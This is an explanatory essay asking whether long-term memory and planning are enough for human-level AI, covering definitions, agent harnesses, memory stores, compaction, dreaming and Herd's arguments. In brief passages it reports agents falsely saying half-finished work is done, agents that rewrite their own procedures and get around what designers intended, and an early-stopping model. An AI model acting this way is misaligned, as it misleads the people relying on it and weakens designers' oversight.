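# Are long-term memory and planning enough for human-level AI?

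## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for an AI system whose abilities are about as broad and as strong as a person's. Most attempts to build AGI now start from a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts numbers called weights, which normally stay fixed afterward. The trained model is called the base model. Developers add software called a harness, which runs the base model in a loop, gives it tools such as a web browser, and manages its memory. The base model and harness together make an agent, which can work toward a goal over many steps.

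A language model alone keeps nothing from one call to the next. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists typical failures of agents on long tasks: the agent loses track of an earlier decision, says that half-finished work is done, or drifts from its goal. These look like failures of memory and planning, which suggests the hypothesis that a capable base model with long-term memory and planning is enough for human-level general intelligence.

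Seth Herd (2023), in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, came close to stating the claim. Herd compared a language model to a person with a superb automatic command of language but no goal-directed agency, no memory of particular past events, no senses and no executive function (the ways a brain directs its own thinking). Herd observed that developers were already adding all of these, and that following human cognition as a rough blueprint looked like a very plausible route to AGI. But Herd's list includes more than memory and planning, and Herd doubted that the additions would be enough to turn the models of 2023 into AI that could endanger humanity.

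### Enough, necessary, or merely next

"Enough" is a strong word. Write $C$ for a capable base model, $M$ for long-term memory, $P$ for planning and $H$ for human-level general intelligence. The sufficiency claim is then

$$C \land M \land P \Rightarrow H.$$

The necessity claim is the converse, $H \Rightarrow M \land P$, meaning that no system reaches the human level without both memory and planning. Someone can accept this and still think other capabilities are missing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, seems to hold this view. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, he lists hierarchical planning and long-term memory among the missing capabilities, adds the ability to invent new scientific hypotheses, and asks whether a system that plays Go at champion level could have invented Go.

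A still weaker claim is that memory is the next bottleneck. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sort AI advances by size, from ordinary engineering through "standard breakthroughs", such as the first reasoning models in 2024, to shifts that reshape the whole field. They judge that lasting memory needs a standard breakthrough, and that ordinary engineering can probably close the other gaps, many of which are in vision. They are giving an opinion about which gap is hardest to close, and they assume that memory is not the only one.

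The difference affects what counts as evidence. If an agent fails because it forgets its instructions, that isn't evidence against the sufficiency claim, because the agent lacked $M$. Only an agent that remembers and plans well but still falls short of people counts against the claim. Whether anyone has achieved memory and planning is therefore a separate question from whether they would be enough.

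The claim also becomes true by definition if "capable base model" covers perception, judgement and invention, or if "memory" covers everything that people do when they learn. It is only worth testing if its terms have narrower meanings, fixed in advance.

### Two readings of "deep memory"

The memory in this hypothesis is sometimes called "deep memory", which is not a standard term. Researchers more often distinguish between textual and parametric memory, as *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (2024) does. Textual memory is text that the agent stores and reads back later, and parametric memory is information in the model's weights. "Deep memory" could mean either very large, lasting textual memory or something built into the model itself.

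The agent that Frieder built for unfamiliar puzzle games (*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, 2026), for example, uses an outside store. While it plays, it writes to files the rules it has confirmed, the hypotheses it has ruled out and scripts it may reuse. The files outlast any one context window, the stretch of text the model can attend to at one time. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, so whatever the agent learns about a game is in its context or in those files.

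In *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, Steve Newman argued that long-term memory will have to be built into a model's architecture and training process. Newman said language models took off when designers built a rich short-term memory into the network through attention, the mechanism that picks out which earlier words matter for predicting the next one. Vector databases fetch stored passages by similarity of meaning and paste them into the context window. Newman thought them inadequate because their entries have no links to one another and the model cannot edit or delete them.

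The argument is strongest in its example of waiting at home for a cable technician. You remember that the last technician had trouble parking, but not that their name was Chip. Both facts are about equally similar to the present situation, but only the first is useful. Newman doubted that a similarity search could tell them apart, but admitted having no practical experience with databases that use it. The complaint about editing is dated, since agents like Frieder's write their own files. Recalling the parking trouble is a harder problem, because the agent has to find a fact it had no reason to look for.

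Newman claims that memory is necessary for human-level AI, and the essay treats it as one of several obstacles. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) also lean toward built-in memory. They call using huge context windows in place of lasting memory a "capability contortion" that takes a lot of compute and is unfit for work that takes weeks. They suggest adding a module that continually adjusts the model's weights as it gains experience.

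Where a system should keep its memories depends on what memory is for. *Continual Learning*, an essay commenting on the Hendrycks definition, distinguishes storing an experience from learning from it. If a system already had every skill it needed, control of a good external store would take it most of the way to human long-term memory. If it lacks some skill, it has to change how it handles new cases, and a record of old ones may not produce that change. Memory in the weights would therefore be a more convincing last ingredient than an external store, but it is harder to build and much less of it exists.

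### Context, horizon and memory

Chen and colleagues distinguish three similarly named properties that are often confused. Long context is a property of the model, measured by how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it can attend to at once. Long horizon is a property of the task, measured by how many decisions or actions in sequence it takes to finish. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, and a system has it if information available at one step or session is still available at a later one, whether in the context window, in an outside store or in the weights.

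A system can have a long context window, long-term memory or a long task horizon without the other two. A model with an enormous context window can read a whole book, answer one question about it and remember nothing in the next session. An assistant can keep a user's preferences for months but only ever handle short chats. As an example of a long horizon, Chen and colleagues describe a harness that works through a long task with a small context window by summarising as it goes, though by their definition a summary is itself a kind of memory. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is a clearer example. With ten discs it takes at least 1,023 moves, but a solver can always work out the next move from the current positions of the discs.

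A bigger context window is therefore not the same as better memory, and the same base model can remember well in one harness and badly in another. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model stayed the same, and scores rose because of two changes: keeping the model's earlier reasoning and using compaction, which replaces a long working history with a shorter version.

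"Long-term" also has more than one meaning. Chen and colleagues point out that some papers use it for anything that outlasts one attempt at a task, and others for anything that outlasts one session with a user. A task's horizon is a number of steps, whereas an agent's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

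### Kinds of memory

The names for the kinds of memory come from psychology, through older AI programs such as Soar that imitated human cognition. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, applied them to agents built on language models. Working memory holds the recent observations, current goals and newly recalled information that the agent needs for its current decision. Many writers equate short-term memory with the context window, as *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) does. Sumers and colleagues define working memory more broadly, as a structure that persists between calls to the model and from which the harness assembles the text for each call.

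Long-term memory comes in three kinds, and Newman's broken cable box involves all of them. Remembering the last technician's trouble with parking is episodic memory, a record of a particular event. Knowing that Bob would be a good stand-in at tomorrow's meeting is semantic memory, which stores facts. Knowing how to get a programme onto the television through a laptop and a phone is procedural memory, or skill.

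Sumers and colleagues find procedural memory in two places, the model's weights and the agent's code. An agent with fixed weights can store any number of episodes and facts, but it can add to its skills only by writing code or instructions for itself. Much of the dispute over deep memory is about whether that is enough. Sumers and colleagues also regard writing to procedural memory as much riskier than storing events or facts, because an agent that rewrites its own procedures can introduce bugs or get around what its designers intended.

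### What planning covers

Planning means choosing actions by their expected later consequences and revising the choice when events turn out differently. In Sumers and colleagues' scheme, an agent plans by proposing one or more actions, assigning each a value, and either selecting one or rejecting them all and starting over. The agent may use lookahead, which means simulating an action's consequences before taking it.

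To look ahead, an agent needs a world model, an internal account of how its surroundings work that it can use to predict what its actions will do. In chess, the rules supply most of this model. In an unfamiliar building or a new job, the agent has to work it out. So "planning" can mean only finding a good sequence of moves under known rules, or it can also include discovering the rules. The broader meaning makes it easier to believe that long-term memory and planning are enough for human-level AI, but it also makes planning much harder to achieve.

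Published tests differ in what they count as planning. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate planning with a puzzle about a 14-day trip to three cities, where the question gives all the flights and dates. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests of how well AI copes with novelty, describes planning as mapping a path to a goal and correcting course as new information arrives. It lists building a predictive model as a separate ability.

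### What counts as human-level

Much of the disagreement depends on how people define $H$. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching or exceeding the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They base their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. An AI needs 100 points to count as an AGI, 10 for each of ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed.

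Planning is worth 1 point of the 100, as a small part of reasoning, and GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, already had that point. GPT-5 scored 57 in all, with 0 for memory storage and 4 for retrieval. Full marks on both would have raised its score to 73. (Retrieval here means fluent and accurate recall, including not making up facts, so a search tool would not earn all of those points.) On this definition, memory and planning would not have been enough for GPT-5, which would still have lacked 27 points across speed, vision, working memory, hearing, reasoning and general knowledge.

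A defender of the claim could fairly reply that GPT-5 was not yet a capable enough base model and that its successors can gain the remaining points without any new ideas. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, expects roughly that. The project's own page gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the profile is better evidence of what the definition requires than of where AI stands now. The total can also mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 points and no memory storage would suffer from a crippling amnesia.

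In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation defines an AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The idea goes back to François Chollet, who in 2019 defined intelligence as how efficiently a system gains new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from the old. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that skill alone is not enough because developers with unlimited training data can "buy" as much of it as they like, and such skill reveals little about how the system would handle something new.

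By this standard, a memory of solved problems helps only if it lets the agent master a new task with less experience. The foundation's game-based test, ARC-AGI-3, covers planning, exploring, modelling and setting goals. If a base model already explores and models well, memory and planning could plausibly be all it still needs. But the foundation declines to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI despite its near-perfect score on the test, because the games are closed and predictable in ways that the world is not.

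Other definitions set different thresholds. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, compares several, including a Google DeepMind standard, which requires AI to match the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and OpenAI's, which requires it to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under OpenAI's standard, long, messy jobs count for far more than puzzles. Todd suspects that even a system with full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure would fall short of AGI, since some abilities are hard to test. Herd, in *Real AGI*, prefers to reserve the term for systems with all the cognitive capacities people have, so the sufficiency claim then depends on whether the list is complete.

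Todd also answers people who say that the raw intelligence already exists and only the right harness is missing. Some of the gaps looked to Todd like gaps in raw skill. Even if only the harness were missing, AGI wouldn't exist until someone built that harness.

### The questions that decide the matter

With these definitions, the claim breaks into three questions that experiments can address. The first and narrowest is whether a model can plan when it has all the rules, since a failure there couldn't be due to poor memory or missing knowledge. The second is whether an agent can find and use what it has stored, including facts nobody asked for, such as the one about parking. The third is whether a store of notes makes an agent better at its work, as practice does for a person, or whether that requires changes to the weights.

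Unfamiliar environments test memory and planning together, because the agent has to discover the rules, remember them and act on them in the same run. Evidence is hardest to get for work that lasts days or weeks, or that depends on judgement and has no answer key. If agents that remember and plan well still do such work worse than people, something else is missing.

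## How present agents store memories and make plans

Most present agents run on the same loop. The harness sends text to the base model, the model replies with an action, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text for the next call. Since the model keeps nothing between calls, anything the agent remembers or plans has to be in that text when the model needs it. The details are easiest to see in coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, because their makers publish accounts of how they work.

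CoALA, a framework for language agents by Sumers and colleagues, has become the standard reference on agent memory, according to *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026). It sorts an agent's actions into four kinds. Retrieval copies information from long-term memory into working memory. Reasoning uses the language model to add new information to working memory. Learning writes to long-term memory. Grounding acts on the outside world, for example by running a command or asking a person a question.

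An agent plans by using retrieval and reasoning to decide which learning or grounding action to take next, so planning isn't a fifth kind of action alongside these four. When it plans, the agent can only take account of what it has retrieved. Memory and planning are therefore less separate than they sound in the claim that the two are enough for human-level AI.

### One pass through the loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, uses the example of a user who asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The work divides between model and harness roughly like this:

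| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Read the goal and notes | Harness | Puts the general instructions, list of tools, project instructions and user's request into one prompt |
| Choose an action | Model | Reasons about the request and asks for a command that prints the README |
| Call the tool | Harness | Runs the command |
| Observe the result | Harness, then model | The harness adds the command and its output to the prompt and sends it all back, and the model reads it |
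| Update the notes | Model, then harness | The model asks to change its plan or a file, and the harness saves the change |
| Repeat or stop | Model | Asks for another tool, or writes a closing message to the user |

One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. In CoALA's terms, running a command is grounding, thinking about its output is reasoning, and saving a note is learning. Grounding and learning overlap in practice, because a coding agent uses the same tools to edit the user's program and to write notes to itself.

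*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), lists building prompts, calling tools and keeping track of the task's state among the harness's jobs. Chen and colleagues report that the harness, rather than the model, often limits the length of the tasks an agent can finish.

### Memory within a session

The simplest memory is the raw history. The harness writes down every message, tool call and result, and the model reads the whole record on every call. This gets expensive. If each of $n$ steps adds $k$ tokens, the harness sends

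$$k(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With 200 steps of 500 tokens each, that is about 10 million tokens, for a history only 100,000 tokens long. OpenAI's servers reduce the cost by reusing earlier computation, but they can only do so when the new prompt begins exactly as the old one did. For that reason, Bolin explains, Codex prefers to add a correction at the end instead of editing an earlier message. If the agent moves to a different folder, the old location stays in the history and a new message gives the new one. The model has to work out which still holds.

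The raw history stays complete until the context window is full, though Anthropic has found that models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the window fills. The window is cleared when the session ends. Claude Code saves a transcript, so a user can reopen an old session, but a new session starts without that transcript.

Compaction makes room in the context window by shortening the conversation history. In an early version of Codex, the user typed a command and the model wrote a summary, which became the start of the new history. Codex now compacts automatically once the history passes a set length. It receives a shorter list of items from OpenAI's server, including an encrypted one that, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". A person could check the earlier summaries for omissions but can't read the encrypted item.

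When Claude Code compacts a conversation into a summary, it keeps the user's requests and important pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. It then rereads the project's main instruction file from disk, so instructions in that file survive.

Any summary may omit something important because the model has to predict what later steps will need. For this reason, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes compaction as an irreversible decision unless the harness keeps the original elsewhere.

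Some harnesses clear the context window and start a fresh agent with a handover document. Anthropic needed to do this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it estimated to be its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this. Claude Opus 4.5, the next model Anthropic tried in the same harness, didn't stop early, so the resets were no longer useful. So at least some apparent memory problems can disappear when the base model improves.

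### Notes, retrieval and complete logs

Note files carry information from one session to the next. A Claude Code user can write standing instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, and the agent also keeps its own notes. Anthropic lists four kinds: the user's role and preferences, corrections and approvals, facts about the project such as deadlines, and pointers to outside information. The agent is supposed to skip anything it could work out from the code.

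The agent keeps an index of its notes and puts the details in separate files. At the start of each session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first. The model opens the other files when it judges that it needs them. A fact can go missing because the model never wrote it down, or wrote it in a file that it doesn't open again. Index lines past the limit also go missing, because the harness doesn't load them in the next session. When the index gets too long, the harness prompts the model to shorten it, so the model must again guess what will matter.

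An agent with a very large store can search it by similarity of meaning instead. An embedding model, a neural network trained for this purpose, turns each stored passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the agent needs something, the harness turns the question into a vector $q$ and compares it with each stored vector $m$, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

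$$\text{similarity}(q,m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}.$$

The model receives only the few highest-ranking passages, even if the memory store holds everything. Newman's example of the cable technician's parking trouble illustrates this weakness.

Similarity doesn't have to be the only measure. Generative Agents, a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues, filled a small simulated town with characters run by a language model. Each character stored events in a list and ranked them by

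$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}.$$

Recency falls as time passes, importance is a rating the model gives an event when storing it, and relevance is similarity to the present situation. A high importance rating could bring back the parking trouble when similarity alone would not, but only if the model predicted when storing the event that it would matter again. The characters also drew general conclusions from their memories, such as "I like to ski now", stored them, and used them to plan their days.

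The form of the store also matters. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stores of plain text, vectors and graphs. A graph records how its entries are connected, which partly addresses Newman's complaint that vector databases contain isolated scraps.

Packer and colleagues built MemGPT in 2023, basing its design on computer operating systems, which move data between a small fast memory and a large slow disk. The context window served as the fast memory. When it filled up, the harness moved older messages into a searchable database and left a summary in their place. The model could call functions to search the database and bring messages back.

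Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service that runs long tasks on the company's computers, works similarly. It writes every event to a log outside the context window. The agent can fetch any part of that log, such as the events just before a particular action, so it can recover details lost in compaction. But it will look for them only if it detects signs that something is missing. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event.

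### Consolidation in the background

Memory stores also become less reliable as they grow. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes how an agent's notes fill up over many sessions with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. In 2023 Sumers and colleagues noted that researchers had paid little attention to changing or deleting memories. *The Missing Knowledge Layer* points out that CoALA groups facts and experiences under long-term memory without separate rules for retaining each. New evidence should replace an old fact, but the memory of a single correction by a user should fade unless it proves to be part of a pattern.

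Several products now reorganize their memories between sessions. ChatGPT's first memory feature, released in April 2024, mostly saved things when the user gave a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares this to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. A year later, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reads past conversations and selects what to keep. OpenAI released a stronger version on 4 June 2026, and the blogger Reece (2026) examined the results the same day.

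Dreaming also revises stored memories. After a trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026", so that ChatGPT stops recommending restaurants there. The user can read a summary of these memories and correct it. OpenAI says the new system recalls facts and follows preferences better than the old ones, but doesn't explain how the process selects what to drop.

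More is public about Codex. *Codex CLI Memories* (2026) describes two stages. Once a session has been idle for six hours, by default, a small model extracts a summary and a set of raw memories from it. When enough of these have accumulated, a second process merges them into one main file and a shorter summary, which the harness adds to the prompt of future sessions. A session that starts an hour after the last one therefore can't yet use memories from that session. Very short sessions may leave no memories, since Codex skips them, as OpenAI's *Memories* explains. Users can also exclude sessions that involved web searches.

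In May, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced the company's own version, also called dreaming. A dream reads the agent's existing notes and the transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new set of notes with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. It leaves the old notes unchanged, so a user who dislikes the new ones can discard them. This is an advantage over ordinary compaction, although someone still has to notice if the new notes are worse.

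All of these processes produce text and leave the model's weights unchanged. Jia and colleagues compare an external store to the hippocampus, which records new events quickly, and a model's weights to the neocortex, which learns slowly and holds consolidated knowledge. On that comparison, a dreaming agent rewrites only its hippocampus. Reece, whose Codex memory folder had grown to 7 megabytes of small text files, found the result "almost indistinguishable from learning". Downes (2026), in *What is agent memory?*, objects that people have no separate store to read from, and that in a brain the model is the memory and its weights never freeze.

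### Reasoning, written plans and sub-agents

Many agents skip parts of CoALA's cycle of proposing, evaluating and selecting actions. ReAct, an influential design from 2022, writes a little reasoning, takes one action, reads the result and reasons again, without ever comparing alternatives. SayCan, a kitchen robot from the same year, scored all 551 of its fixed skills, such as finding an apple, and chose the best, but it did no intermediate reasoning and planned only a single step.

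Present coding agents are still built around ReAct-style step-by-step reasoning. The model can consider later consequences as it reasons, but the harness doesn't require it to. If an early choice is bad, the agent will find out only when a later result shows it.

A written plan helps the agent keep track of its progress through a task. Codex gives the model a tool for updating its plan, with one field for the plan and an optional field for an explanation. The tool has no field for what the model expects each step to achieve, so it is closer to a to-do list than to a simulation. Claude Code has a plan mode in which the agent reads files and runs exploratory commands, then asks the user to approve a plan before it changes any code.

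An agent can revise its plan only if it can tell that the plan has gone wrong. Anthropic advises users to give the agent a check it can run, such as a test suite, because otherwise the agent alone decides when it has finished.

An agent can split a larger job among sub-agents. In Claude Code, a sub-agent normally starts with its own fresh context window, does one part of the work, and returns a summary to the main agent. This keeps the details out of the main agent's window, but the main agent doesn't see anything the summary leaves out.

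Anthropic has also tried dividing the work by role. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator built the software, and an evaluator clicked through the running program and reported faults. Anthropic had the planner avoid technical detail because a mistake there would have spread to everything built on it. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished.

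Anthropic gave this team and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a program that makes video games. The team's planner expanded the request into 16 features over ten stages. The single agent's program looked reasonable at first, but its games didn't respond to the controls. The team's games worked, with some minor flaws, but the run cost more than 20 times as much. This is weak evidence about how large the benefit usually is, because it was only one request and the system's designer judged the results.

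With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic could stop dividing the work into stages, because the model kept a long build coherent without them. The planner still helped, because without one the generator started building immediately and produced a less ambitious program. Better base models had therefore replaced some, but not all, of the planning done by the harness.

### Tree search

An agent can also compare several futures before it acts. In a tree search, each possible action is a branch, and each branch leads to further actions. The agent simulates some way down the tree, estimates how good the resulting situations are, and passes those values back to the first choice. If $f(s,a)$ is the situation that the agent predicts after action $a$ in situation $s$, the value of that action is the value of the best action that could follow it:

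$$Q(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q\big(f(s,a),\,a'\big).$$

At the edge of the tree, where the agent stops simulating, it uses an estimate instead.

Suppose a coding agent can either patch a faulty function or replace it. Its model rates the immediate result of the patch at 0.7 and that of the replacement at 0.5, so the agent would choose the patch if it looked no further. It then simulates one more step. The same fault would turn up elsewhere after the patch, so even the best next action leads to a situation worth 0.4, while the best action after the replacement leads to one worth 0.8. The agent uses these values to re-rate the two options and chooses the replacement.

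Two designs from 2023 apply search to language models. Tree of Thoughts keeps several partial solutions to a puzzle, has the model rate them, and backtracks from the poor ones. RAP uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulations, averages the resulting values for each action, and explores promising branches more. In both, the model supplies the possible moves and rates them, so even a thorough search can go wrong if the model misjudges what an action would do.

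Neither Bolin's account of Codex nor Anthropic's of Claude Code describes a search of this kind. Both agents commit to one action at a time. Claude Code saves copies of files before editing them, which makes it possible to try an approach and then undo it. This works for much of programming, but Anthropic warns that the copies can't reverse actions on remote systems, such as a change to a live database. The agent would have to predict the consequences of those actions before taking them.

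### A task in three sessions

Suppose a company keeps each customer's name in one database column, `full_name`, and wants separate columns for first and last names. An agent does the work in three sessions, each starting with an empty context window. It follows a pattern that AI Engineer (2026) describes in a write-up from its European conference. In the first session, the agent turns the request into a list of features and a progress file, and it begins each later session by reading the progress file.

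During the first session, the user mentions that the company's mobile app, whose code is in a different repository, will keep reading `full_name` until a new version comes out in March. The agent correctly leaves the old column in place but doesn't write down why.

| | Notes at the end | Plan at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | Added `first_name` and `last_name` and filled them from `full_name`. Kept `full_name` for now. All tests pass. | Add columns: done. Switch the website to them: next. Clean up: later. |
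| Session 2 | The website reads the new columns and writes to all three. Nothing in this repository reads `full_name`. All tests pass. | Add columns: done. Switch the website: done. Clean up: next. |
| Session 3 | Website writes only to the new columns. Removed `full_name`. All tests pass. | All done. |

In the third session, the agent reads that it kept the old column "for now". It checks that no code in the repository reads the column, then deletes it. The tests pass because they cover only the website, but customers' names disappear from the mobile app.

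The agent planned sensibly given its notes. A tree search would have made the same mistake, since a simulation that left out the mobile app would rate the deletion as safe. The missing fact is still in the transcript of the first session, and a search for `full_name` would find it, but the agent has no particular reason to search. A background process that reread the transcripts might have recovered the fact, if it flagged a passing remark about March as important. The agent could also have avoided the mistake if its notes had included the line "Keep `full_name` until the mobile app's March release."

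A careful engineer might have stopped at "for now" and asked someone what it meant. It's unclear whether an agent that did the same would be planning better or showing something else, such as judgement.

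## The case that memory and planning are enough

Seth Herd would probably call the careful engineer's pause executive function. Herd studied complex human thought with neural network models of the brain for about 23 years before moving to AI safety. As a rough test, Herd suggested in a 2023 essay that you are using executive function if you have to stop and think, or turn your attention back to the right thing. On that view, an agent that reads "for now" and deletes the column anyway lacks executive function, which engineers can add.

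### Herd's argument

Herd pointed out that a person using a chatbot does the executive work of setting a goal, writing a prompt, judging the answer, and deciding whether to follow up or try again. AutoGPT, an experimental program from 2023, gave this work to software. The user typed in a goal, and the program had a language model split it into subgoals, act on one, and judge the result before moving to the next. Herd admitted that AutoGPT had done little of real use and often got stuck in loops. But it had been surprisingly easy to build, and many of its faults had obvious remedies that nobody had tried, such as asking the model whether its recent actions looked repetitive.

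Herd thought GPT-4 was already better than people at fast, automatic thinking. But like other models of early 2023, it had to decide in a single pass, and it couldn't recognise that a decision was important and spend longer on it. Someone who needs to cross a rickety bridge might first spend a long time recalling how earlier risks turned out and imagining what could go wrong.

OpenAI's o1, the first of the 2024 reasoning models, removed much of that limit. In the discussion under *Real AGI*, Herd took o1 as a sign that reasoning is straightforward to add once the base model is good enough. OpenAI did add it quickly, but by training the model, whereas the 2023 essay had mostly described software around the model. Herd had warned in that essay that continued development of large models might overtake this software-based approach.

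Herd put the claim more boldly in later comments, writing in one that "a bit of work on episodic memory and executive function" leads to AGI, using perhaps ten times as many calls to the model as ordinary prompting. In another, Herd summed up the 2023 essay as a case that language models might be nearly AGI, needing only memory, better executive function and a little more progress on the models themselves. Herd therefore didn't think the base models were quite good enough yet. Executive function also includes keeping a goal in mind and catching one's own errors, so Herd's argument supports the claim about memory and planning only if "planning" is defined broadly.

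### Four premises and a missing step

Herd doesn't number the steps, but the argument seems to need these:

1. The base model already supplies knowledge and general reasoning.
2. Its main deficits are in memory and goal-directed control.
3. Engineers can supply both without a breakthrough.
4. The parts strengthen one another.

**General reasoning.** The best evidence would come from short tasks that are unlike anything in the training data and give the model all the information it needs. After o1 came out, Herd wrote that models could do almost all short tasks "framed in language" better than people. The framing is the weak point, because by the time a task is a well-posed question, somebody has usually decided what the problem is and which facts are relevant. Herd answers that other neural networks can translate the world into language and code where people haven't already done so, which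 is more plausible for office work than for repairing a boiler.

A researcher could test the premise that memory and control are the main deficits by keeping the base model fixed, improving only those two abilities, and checking whether the failures on long tasks go away. Two changes to the harness tripled OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3, which is evidence for the premise. Anthropic found that an apparent memory problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 disappeared when it switched to a better base model, which is evidence against it. The premise's main weakness is that Herd listed the deficits by comparing models with what psychologists know about people, so the list would miss any ability people rely on that psychologists haven't identified.

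Herd has worked on two large projects that combined separate models of mental abilities, and called the experience "a nightmare". Herd argues that language models should make this easier because they can interpret another component's output and work out what to do with it. One reader of *Real AGI* disagreed, writing that the only method that has worked in AI is optimisation with very little built-in structure, so a system will have to learn the connections between its parts. The history of o1 fits the reader's view at least as well as Herd's.

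Another commenter objected that good ideas take years to become reliable products. Researchers published chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, in 2022, and o1 followed about two years later. Self-driving cars have taken far longer, counting from the robot car races of 2007. Herd replied that people building chatbots already found stored memories useful, although searching them became too slow as the stores grew. The objection is about how soon the additions will work, which Herd estimated would take five years or less.

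Better evidence would be an agent that improves with experience. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests for this in six areas, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. The tasks in each area share a hidden structure, such as an opponent's strategy in a game, which an agent can discover only if it carries information from one task to the next. The score separates what an agent learned from what it could already do. Agents, including those with dedicated memory systems, often overfitted, drawing too much from what they had just seen. So agents can store information from earlier tasks, but they don't yet learn from it reliably.

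Executive function and memory can strengthen each other. In Herd's example, an agent that fails to order a hairbrush online first uses executive function to work out which part of the task went wrong. If the order form failed, the agent searches its memory for orders on similar websites. If it never found a hairbrush, it looks for times when hairbrushes went by another name. Better control thus improves the search. This might even help with Newman's cable technician, since an agent that asked itself what could go wrong with the visit might recall the parking. Memory also helps planning, because the agent can plan in large chunks and retrieve the details of each one when it gets there.

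A researcher could check this by running one agent in four versions. Let $S_0$ be its score with neither addition, $S_M$ with memory, $S_P$ with planning and $S_{MP}$ with both. The two additions strengthen each other if

$$S_{MP} - S_0 > (S_M - S_0) + (S_P - S_0).$$

If the plain agent scored 20%, memory alone raised that to 30% and planning alone raised it to 35%, an agent with both would have to score above 45% for the combined gain to exceed the sum of the separate gains. Herd's essay relies on examples and human psychology and includes no such comparison. Mistakes can also spread between memory and planning, as when a gap in the agent's notes led it to delete the customers' names.

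Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. An agent without its *main* deficits could still have smaller ones, and parts that strengthen each other needn't add up to a human level of ability. Herd fills this gap with what I would call the best idea in the argument

Herd thinks an agent that can learn as it goes and reflect on its own thinking can repair its remaining weaknesses itself, so it only has to be good enough to learn the rest. People often do this when they face a long and unfamiliar job. They ask someone how it's done, or ask themselves questions and work out the answers. They don't get every step right, but they check their work and correct it.

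This argument depends almost entirely on memory. If memory holds only events and facts, an agent can record that it lacks a skill, but it can't learn the skill through practice.

### The comparison with amnesia

People with dense anterograde amnesia can barely form new memories of events. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, observes that they "are not highly employable for knowledge work", and expects companies to give agents better memory for the same economic reason. The comparison illustrates how somebody can be intelligent and still be unable to carry a long project through. Similarly, a commenter who had watched Claude play the video game Pokémon thought the model seemed overqualified for the game but kept losing track of what it had done.

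But amnesia takes away less than the comparison suggests. Herd counts at least four kinds of learning in people: working memory; episodic memory; semantic and habit learning, which builds up knowledge and routines through repetition; and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever has led to reward. Damage to the medial temporal lobe, which handles new episodes, mainly destroys the memory of events. Herd notes under *Real AGI* that a person with dense amnesia can still use new knowledge if it is repeated. Henry Molaison, the best-known amnesia patient, got better over several days at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, though he never remembered trying it before.

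| Kind of learning | Person with dense amnesia | Agent with notes and fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Yes | Yes, in the context window |
| Memory of events | Almost none | Yes, if the agent writes them down and finds them again |
| Gradual learning of facts and habits | Yes, with repetition | No |
| Learning from reward during use | Yes | No |

An agent with a notebook is therefore nearly the reverse of Molaison, who could improve with practice but couldn't remember practicing. The agent keeps a record of its practice but doesn't improve with it. In 2024 Herd estimated that agents had "one and a fraction" of the four kinds.

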